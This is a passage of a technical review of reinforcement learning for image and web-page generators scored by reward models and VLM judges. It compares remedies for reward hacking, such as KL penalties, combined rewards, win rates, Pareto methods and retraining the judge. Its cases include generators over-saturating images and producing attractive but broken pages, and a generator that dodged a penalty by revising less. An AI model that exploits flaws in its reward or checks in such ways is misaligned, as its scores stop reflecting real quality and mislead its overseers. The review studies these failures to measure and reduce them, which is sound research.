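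In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with this penalty and raised its accuracy on prompts about object counts, colours and positions from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%. Four automatic measures of image quality stayed about the same. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, image quality did not decline, but the images for a given prompt became very similar. They also report that a run with a suitable $\beta$ took longer to reach the same high reward as a run without the penalty but produced better images, so the penalty is not just a form of early stopping.

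Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, had less success with the penalty. Training Stable Diffusion 3 without the penalty raised its PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82. With the penalty, the score reached only 21.84, about an eighth of the gain, and the images looked worse too. They conclude that a large penalty weight $\beta$ blocks learning, while a small one fails to prevent reward hacking. Their runs may also have been too short for the penalised version to catch up.

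Even a well-chosen $\beta$ may only delay reward hacking. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a moderate penalty reduced early hacking when a FLUX.2 model was trained on several rewards at once. But in *DiT-Reward* (2026), the generator eventually hacked both reward models tested despite a KL penalty. Faces and objects became rigid and front-facing, and invented details accumulated, while the DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06.

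The penalty limits how far the generator moves but has no information about whether the move is an improvement. In the best-of-$n$ example, choosing the best of 16 ordinary images moves the distribution by $\ln 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.84$ units of KL divergence. Raising the share of flawed images from 1% to 50%, with the rest unchanged, costs

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.61.$$

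A penalty loose enough to allow the useful change would also allow half the images to be flawed. This fits the result for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

Two other methods, described in Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO, change what the penalty applies to. GARDO penalises images whose scores are uncertain, so it offers little protection when the judge is confident and wrong. DDRL penalises a generator when it stops producing the kinds of images found in real data. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) repairs GRPO's limit on the size of each training step, which often fails in image generators. The paper reports that this reduces over-optimisation but cannot remove hacking caused by the reward model's limitations.

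### Several rewards at once

A generator that has to satisfy several judges should find it harder to exploit the weaknesses of one. This works best when the judges look for different things. Ban and colleagues (October 2026) combined three rewards: a preference model trained on votes from the Arena website, a checklist of what the prompt asks for, and a checklist of unwanted additions. The last applied only to prompts that leave little room for invention. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the trained generators with the originals:

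| Reward | FLUX.2-dev wins | Ideogram 4 wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 26.6% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 40.1% |
| Preference, requested content and unwanted additions | 64.2% | 55.3% |

All the Ideogram runs also had a reward for rendering text correctly. Each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints, so even at its best checkpoint, preference training alone only matched the original FLUX.2-dev. It made Ideogram 4 much worse. The judges sometimes disagreed about whether a model had improved. GPT-5.4 preferred the Ideogram model trained on preference and requested content in 57.9% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred it in 40.1%.

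Some hacking remained with all three rewards. Ban and colleagues examined 205 cases in which the trained FLUX model had failed and found two recurring faults. The model added unrequested garbled text, and it turned illustrations into photographs. They wrote a detector for each fault. Adding a reward for images that passed the detectors gave a win rate of 52.6%, while using the detectors as a veto gave 63.5%. The veto cancels an image's above-average preference score if a detector finds a fault, but it gives no bonus for passing. A bonus would have given the generator another score to exploit.

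The veto did not improve on the 64.2% win rate achieved without detectors, although wins due to clean text rose from 3% to 9%. Averaging the weights of the two trained models worked better than either, with a win rate of 66.0%. In blind votes on Arena, this combined model's rating was 69 points above the original's, so people should prefer it in about 60% of direct comparisons.

These votes are much better evidence than a rising reward, but the preference model's training votes came from the same website, Arena, which also employs several of the researchers. The votes therefore show that the generator got better at pleasing Arena's users, whose preferences may differ from those of designers. The filter for training prompts also favoured visual descriptions over requests for slides, marketing material, logos or overlaid text, so the results provide little evidence about graphic design.

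Combining rewards does not remove a weakness they all share. Ban and colleagues' rewards for FLUX.2-dev all used Qwen3.6-27B, which served as the base of the preference model, answered the checklists and ran the detectors, so the rewards may all miss the same faults. The detectors also cover only the kinds of fault that someone has already noticed.

When a generator is trained on two rewards at once, one can also keep the other from improving. Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on both PickScore and a text-reading program. Text accuracy rose to 91%, but PickScore fell slightly, to 21.60.

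### Win rates in place of scores

GRPO can magnify very small differences in score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but from about step 160 the images became severely over-saturated. Training on UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark.

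Their method compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. In a group of eight, an image that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or 0.71. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the results by checking whether each image met the specific demands of its prompt:

| Training reward | Demands met |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 61.3% |
| HPSv2 | 58.8% |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8% |
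| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6% |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3% |
| Pref-GRPO (pairwise verdicts by UnifiedReward-Think) | 69.5% |

The row with converted scores uses the same judge as the row above it and changes only the form of the reward, which helps separate the effect of the reward's form from that of the judge. Wang and colleagues found that the conversion greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, which supports their claim that win rates make training more stable. But the conversion accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gained over UnifiedReward scores, and the rest came with the switch to a different judge.

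The Pref-GRPO paper's explanation of the stability is also incomplete. The method divides win rates by their own standard deviation, so the advantages have the same overall spread as they would with raw scores. If a judge ranks eight nearly identical images consistently, their win rates will run from 0 to 1, and training will still treat the trivial differences as large. Win rates do reduce the effect of an extreme score. If seven of eight images tie and one scores higher, that image's advantage is 2.65 with raw scores. With win rates and no ties, the top image's advantage is always 1.53. The generator will therefore learn more slowly from a flawed image that the judge greatly overrates, but that image will still get the highest reward in its group.

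The increase in computing time is moderate. With eight images per group, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with 16 images it took 22 seconds instead of 5. Reversing 10% of the verdicts at random lowered the final result only from 69.5% to 67.9%, but that test didn't cover a consistent preference in the judge. The choice of judge would matter a lot for posters, because UnifiedReward-think did no better than chance on the more closely matched posters in Lai and colleagues' tests.

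### Pareto methods

In a weighted sum of rewards, a large gain on one reward can offset a loss on another. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which, after 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.3% but two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

Pareto methods compare images on each reward separately instead of adding the rewards up. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Suppose three images for the same prompt have these scores for matching the prompt and for appearance: A has 0.9 and 0.5, B has 0.6 and 0.8, and C has 0.6 and 0.4. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other, so A and B form the Pareto frontier. Ba and colleagues find the frontier for each prompt and train the generator to move dominated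 images towards it. They use a technique called optimal transport to match images to frontier points so that the total squared distance between their scores is small.

They argue that the usual methods cause reward hacking by setting one target for all prompts, although the highest achievable score differs between prompts. An image of a plain grey pebble may never score as high as one of a sunset, so training the generator toward the same target for both will lead it to exploit flaws in the judge. This is plausible, but their formula subtracts the reward from a constant target, and a constant doesn't affect the direction of training. The more likely problem is that ordinary training continues to raise scores after the images for a prompt are as good as they can get without hacking. A separate frontier for each prompt gives training a stopping point.

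Ba and colleagues also count how often an image improves on all the rewards at once. With their method, 48.0% of images improved on both rewards when there were two, and 17.1% improved on all four when there were four. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the figures would be 25% and 6.3%. Human evaluators preferred the method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons, but at least one of the four scores fell for about 83% of images, which an average would not show.

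The method does not protect against errors that all the judges share, because an image that every judge overrates will be on the frontier. Weak judges also need separate treatment. Ba and colleagues use GPT-4o to look for early signs of collapse, remove the reward responsible and return to an earlier version of the generator. This depends on another VLM detecting faults while they are still slight.

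### Retraining the judge against the generator

The remedies above mostly keep the judge fixed, so a weakness that the generator finds stays available. Mao and colleagues update the judge during training instead:

1. Stable Diffusion 3 generates images, and PickScore scores them. It also scores reference images for the same prompts, made by a different generator, Qwen-Image.
2. GRPO trains the generator on these scores.
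3. If the generated images start to score higher on average than the references, the program treats this as a sign of hacking. It then retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to tell the two sets apart, with the references as the good examples.
4. The generator continues with the updated judge.

This generator's final PickScore was 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary GRPO, but twelve expert evaluators preferred its images for quality in 70% of comparisons. This is good evidence against relying on the reward score to compare image quality.

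Retraining did not remove PickScore's bias entirely. The evaluators preferred the new images to the original Stable Diffusion 3's on aesthetics 72.6% of the time, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality. They got better results by replacing PickScore with DINO, a network that learned to represent images without preference labels. They added a small classifier, trained it to tell reference images from generated ones, and used its output as the reward. The evaluators preferred the resulting images to the original model's on aesthetics, quality and match to the prompt.

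With this method, the reference images define what counts as good. The judge learns to recognise Qwen-Image's style, including any faults, so it cannot reward a generator for surpassing Qwen-Image. Better references could raise that limit, and the method may not need many. Similarity to the references, measured by DINO, rose from 0.592 to 0.621 with 200 reference images and to 0.619 with 1,000. Professional designers' work could serve as references for posters, but Mao and colleagues tried changing the style only with anime and science-fiction pictures, where readable text and a clear hierarchy matter much less than in posters.

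## Training web page generators on screenshot scores

Most web page generators are language models that write code. Code alone does not show how a page will look, so training puts a browser between the generator and the judge:

1. The generator writes several versions of a page for the same brief.
2. A program builds each version and opens it in a browser.
3. The program takes screenshots, and a VLM scores them.
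4. GRPO or a similar method makes the code of high-scoring pages more likely.

An image generator always produces a picture, but a web page generator writes code that can fail to run, and one wrong character may turn a good page into a blank one. A screenshot also doesn't show everything that makes a page good. A menu that never opens looks the same as one that works, and a page with every element fixed at pixel coordinates can look perfect in the screenshot but have a broken layout on a phone. Reward hacking can therefore produce attractive pages that work badly, and even a designer judging from the screenshots could miss the problem.

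### The staged reward in WebGen-R1

In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write multi-page websites. The model fills in a fixed template that contains the build settings and basic navigation code. They first trained it to imitate 600 websites generated by GPT-4.1, then trained it for 400 steps using GRPO with a group size of 16.

The reward has stages, so that the expensive judge sees only sites that run. A program first checks that the required files and commands are present, then tries to build the site. If either step fails, the reward is 0. Otherwise it is

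$$R = a + 0.1f + 0.1t.$$

Here $a$ is a grade from 0 to 5 that GPT-4o gives after seeing the brief and the screenshots. The grading instructions cover correct rendering, relevance to the brief, layout, and "Modernness & Beauty". The function score $f$ is 1 if the site runs without error messages, and the format score $t$ is 1 if the generator wrote its plan between the required tags.

The function score is a weak test, because a button with no code behind it produces no error message. It also has little weight, so a site with a grade of 4 and several errors gets a higher reward than an error-free site with a grade of 3. But it can determine which of several sites with the same grade ranks higher, and GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. If four sites receive rewards of 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 and 4.1, the last has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if its grade had been a full point lower.

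Jiang and colleagues tested the result on 101 briefs. A GPT-4o agent measured functional success by clicking links, submitting forms and checking what happened. The appearance scores in the second and third rows are calculated from published percentage gains.

| Generator | Sites that render | Appearance (0 to 5) | Functional success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before training | 30.6% | 2.73 | 1.6% |
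| Imitation only | 30.7% | 3.24 | 20.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26.8% | 3.06 | 18.2% |
| WebGen-R1 (both) | 95.9% | 3.94 | 29.2% |
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 3.34 | 46.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.90 | 57.7% |

The clearest gain is in reliability. Almost all of the trained model's sites render, which neither kind of training achieved alone. The gain in functionality is smaller, and imitation training alone produced two thirds of it.

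The appearance scores are harder to compare because each model's average may cover a different set of briefs. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 3.14 although only 8.9% of its sites rendered properly, so the averages can't count failed sites as zeros.

GPT-4o graded WebGen-R1's sites as highly as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but only half as many worked. WebGen-R1 came closest to Claude on checks of the requested design, such as the background colour (54.9% against 62.9%). It was much further behind on checks of displayed data (30.4% against 72.1%) and of functions (15.9% against 46.5%). A reward based mostly on screenshots would be expected to produce this pattern, but limited coding ability may explain much of it, because Qwen3-32B, which did not have this training, was almost as lopsided (32.5% on design and 11.4% on functions).

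Jiang and colleagues also varied the weights of $f$ and $t$ between 0 and 1, and found that 0.1 for both worked best. A higher weight on error-free running generally lowered the appearance score and the share of sites that rendered, and often lowered functional success too. One possible reason is that a site with fewer features has fewer chances to produce an error, so a high weight favours bare pages.

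None of the experiments removed the appearance grade, so they don't show how much of the improvement would have come from rewarding sites only for building and running.

### Revising pages and comparing versions

A reward of zero for failed pages is also central to *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is given screenshots of each page just after loading and again one and two seconds later, so it can detect some animation. It scores the page and suggests changes, and the generator then revises its work. The share of valid renders rose from about 40% to about 80% during training.

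Some revisions made the page worse. Li and colleagues first penalised these, but the generator learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often. They then switched to accepting a revision only if it scored higher than the best version so far, with up to ten attempts per round.

This rule guarantees that the scores of accepted pages rise, but not that their quality does. Suppose all ten attempts are exactly as good as the current page and the scores differ only by chance. The current page has the highest of the eleven scores with a probability of 1/11, so at least one attempt will beat it 91% of the time. (Ties would lower this figure.)

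*UI2Code^N* uses comparisons differently. Its generator, a nine-billion-parameter VLM, writes code to reproduce a given screenshot rather than designing a page freely, so the judge only has to decide which version is closer to the target.

A version that fails to render gets −1. The judge compares the others in pairs. Each of these gets 1 point, plus 1 for every win and half a point for every tie. If 12 of 16 versions render, a version that wins eight comparisons, ties one and loses two gets 9.5. When the task is to improve an existing draft, a version that is further from the target than the draft gets 0.

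This reward worked better than separate scores for both new drafts and revisions. On revisions of real web pages, the model trained on separate scores was not reliably better than it had been before reinforcement learning. Using CLIP similarity as the reward made new drafts worse. Direct comparison should help when versions differ only slightly, because VLMs often give a page the same score with and without a small fault.

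But some of the advantage may come from a better judge. The researchers fine-tuned the comparison judge, GLM-4.5V, on 8,500 examples labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raised its agreement with people from 62% to 94%. The separate scores appear to come from GLM-4.5V without this fine-tuning.

Comparing every pair was also cheap here. It took only 2.2% of the training time, because writing and rendering the code took much longer.

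The researchers also checked whether the generator had learned to place elements at exact coordinates. The share of elements placed this way fell slightly during reinforcement learning, from 0.7% to 0.5%, which is good evidence that the higher scores did not come from this shortcut. The result does not rule out other shortcuts, such as fixed widths that suit only one screen size or pictures in place of text.

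### Combining build, appearance and interaction

A program can click on a page to test whether it works, and two systems include such tests in the reward. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained two models called AesCoder, with four and seven billion parameters. The reward gives a weight of 0.1 to a syntax check, 0.8 to GPT-5's score for a full-page screenshot, and 0.1 to an interaction score. For the interaction score, a GPT-4o agent tries up to three important elements and counts how many respond correctly.

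The published formula includes no rescaling, and if the scores enter it on their original scales, appearance counts for more than the weights suggest. GPT-5's score runs to 100 and would contribute up to 80 points, while three successful interactions would add 0.3. Still, reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's average from 0.62 to 1.04 working interactions per page, so either the researchers rescaled the scores or better-looking pages also tended to work better.

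An ablation compared this reward with one in which the judge read only the page's code. On a 100-point appearance scale, the smaller model scored 78.1 after imitation, 79.0 after training on scores for the code, and 81.9 with the full reward. Seeing and using the page thus gave a better training signal than reading its code, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the screenshots from that of the clicks.

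Training on appearance alone does not always damage function. In a simpler version of ReLook without revisions, Qwen's visual score rose from 21.6 to 24.9 out of 100 on one test set, while the share of unit tests it passed fell from 65.0% to 63.3% on another test set. Llama improved on both measures.

Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebUIProof* that no single signal is enough, because training on interaction tests alone leads to minimal pages that work, and training on screenshots alone improves the appearance without making the page behave correctly. The first problem may arise because they derive the training tests from the page that the generator has just produced, so a page with one working button faces very few tests.

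The VisRL method combines the build result, a screenshot score and the share of interaction tests passed. The benchmark used to evaluate it has 219 tasks and about 3,000 interaction tests. A page earns full credit for completing a test, half for partially completing it, and none if it does not build. The table covers the 149 ordinary web tasks, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

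| Generator | Reward | Pages that fail to build | Score on all tests | Score on pages that build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None (imitation only) | 56.3% | 26.1% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Screenshots | 41.4% | 38.8% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Combined | 36.1% | 41.8% | 65% |
| MiMo-7B | None (imitation only) | 58.7% | 23.8% | 58% |
| MiMo-7B | Screenshots | 51.4% | 27.1% | 56% |
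| MiMo-7B | Combined | 40.2% | 33.4% | 56% |

The combined reward beat screenshots alone for both generators but, judging by the last column, its whole lead seems to have come from pages that would otherwise not have built. Pages that did build worked about equally well under the two rewards. The additional pages that built may have been harder, which would hide some improvement.

Results on the other 70 tasks, which involve 3D simulations, fit this explanation. All of Qwen's pages built successfully under either reward, and the combined reward's lead shrank to 0.9 percentage points (37.4% against 36.5%). Tsai and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for rewarding successful builds, but weaker evidence that the interaction tests improved the pages' behaviour. These results measure function, so they don't show whether the combined reward produced better-looking pages.

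### Who judged the finished pages

Because the generator is trained to raise one VLM judge's score, a higher score from that judge is weak evidence of better design. A different VLM is a better check, though it may share some of the first one's biases. The most useful test is to have people compare pages the same generator made before and after training.

| System | Judge of appearance in training | Judge of appearance in testing | Did people compare results before and after? |
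| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGen-R1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | No |
| AesCoder | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | No, only with rival models |
| ReLook | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, on 100 tasks |
| UI2Code^N | GLM-4.5V, fine-tuned on Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels | Mainly o4-mini for drafts and Gemini 2.5 Pro for revisions | Yes, on 69 edits to existing pages |
| VisRL | A VLM | Main results measure function only | No |

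WebGen-R1 bases its claim of better appearance only on GPT-4o's scores. Three front-end developers rated 101 websites, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the reward. This is evidence that the reward can separate good sites from bad ones, but it does not show that people preferred the trained model's sites to the original model's.

The only evidence that training improved AesCoder's designs also comes from VLM scores. GPT-5 chose the better of two pages for the imitation data, supplied most of the reward and then scored the test pages. On that test, the four-billion-parameter AesCoder scored 81.9 points, compared with 81.0 for GPT-5's own pages.

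Xiao and colleagues validated their test with pages from ten mainstream models. Its ranking of those models almost matched one based on public votes, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. But none of those models had been trained on this reward, so the result provides little evidence about whether the judge remains accurate for AesCoder.

People also compared AesCoder's pages with those of four other models, using 100 briefs for each comparison model. AesCoder won more than 55% of comparisons with GLM-4-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and close to 50% of those with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The raters appear to have been the same three professors and seven graduate students who helped validate the test, not professional designers.

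This is indirect evidence of some improvement. GPT-5 had scored Qwen3-Coder-30B (73.7) and the starting model for the smaller AesCoder (73.3) almost equally, so people might also prefer AesCoder to its starting model, though probably only modestly.

ReLook has a direct human comparison. Five annotators ran pages from the trained and original Qwen models without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the trained model's page was better on 50 tasks, equal on 30 and worse on 20. (Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues write that they ran no additional human studies, which is hard to reconcile with this result.)

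The preference is too large to be due to chance, but it may have little to do with design. If about 40 more pages in every 100 rendered after training than before, that alone could explain most of the 50 wins.

Gemini's scores also do not establish that working pages became more attractive. They rose from 21.6 to 27.9 out of 100 on a sample of 300 tasks, with failed pages counted as zero. If the test pages rendered at the same rates as the training pages, the average for pages that rendered would have fallen from about 54 to 35. This estimate is uncertain because the published render rates cover only training.

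The evidence for *UI2Code^N* is stronger. Four VLMs scored its copies of web pages before and after reinforcement learning, and all four gave higher scores afterwards, by 6.4 to 9.5 points. GLM-4.5V was the training judge's base model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled the judge's examples. The gains were just as large with the other two VLMs, at 9.3 points for o4-mini and 9.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

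Copies of a page can also be compared with the original without a VLM. With reinforcement learning, the score for matching element positions rose from 81.7 to 83.8, and the score for matching colours from 69.7 to 72.6. People did not compare copies made before and after this training, but they did rate edits to existing pages, and the average rating rose from 4.60 to 4.87 out of 5. These results measure how accurately the model followed a target or an instruction, so they do not show that it became a better designer.

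### Testing with professional designers

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) is a good model for an independent test. It gave 30 briefs to ten commercial tools that build websites and apps, including Lovable, Figma Make and Replit, and collected 4,075 votes on pairs of results. The 194 invited raters had professional experience in interface design or related work, and about two thirds described themselves as designers.

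The raters did not know which tool had made each page, and the two pages appeared in random positions. Raters had to view both in full before answering one question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" This question makes personal taste less important than professional standards, though the answer still depends on both how the page looks and how complete it seems.

Jung and colleagues gave each tool up to two attempts at a brief, with limited repairs, and used the first page that displayed properly. Failed pages therefore could not decide the vote, though they may have done so in ReLook's human study.

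Orchids won 67.5% of its comparisons and Replit won 38.9%, while several tools in the middle were too close to separate. The 45 possible pairs of tools averaged only about 90 votes each. Figma Make also received shorter briefs because of a limit on input length. The study dates from August 2025, includes no human-made pages and tests none of the trained systems discussed here.

The same procedure could measure the effect of training on screenshot scores. Designers would compare pages from one generator before and after training, using only briefs for which both versions produce a page that runs. A separate count of failed pages would measure reliability. If designers preferred the trained version 55% of the time, a study would need about 800 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Votes on the same two pages are not independent, so a few votes on each of several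 hundred briefs would be better than many votes on a few briefs.
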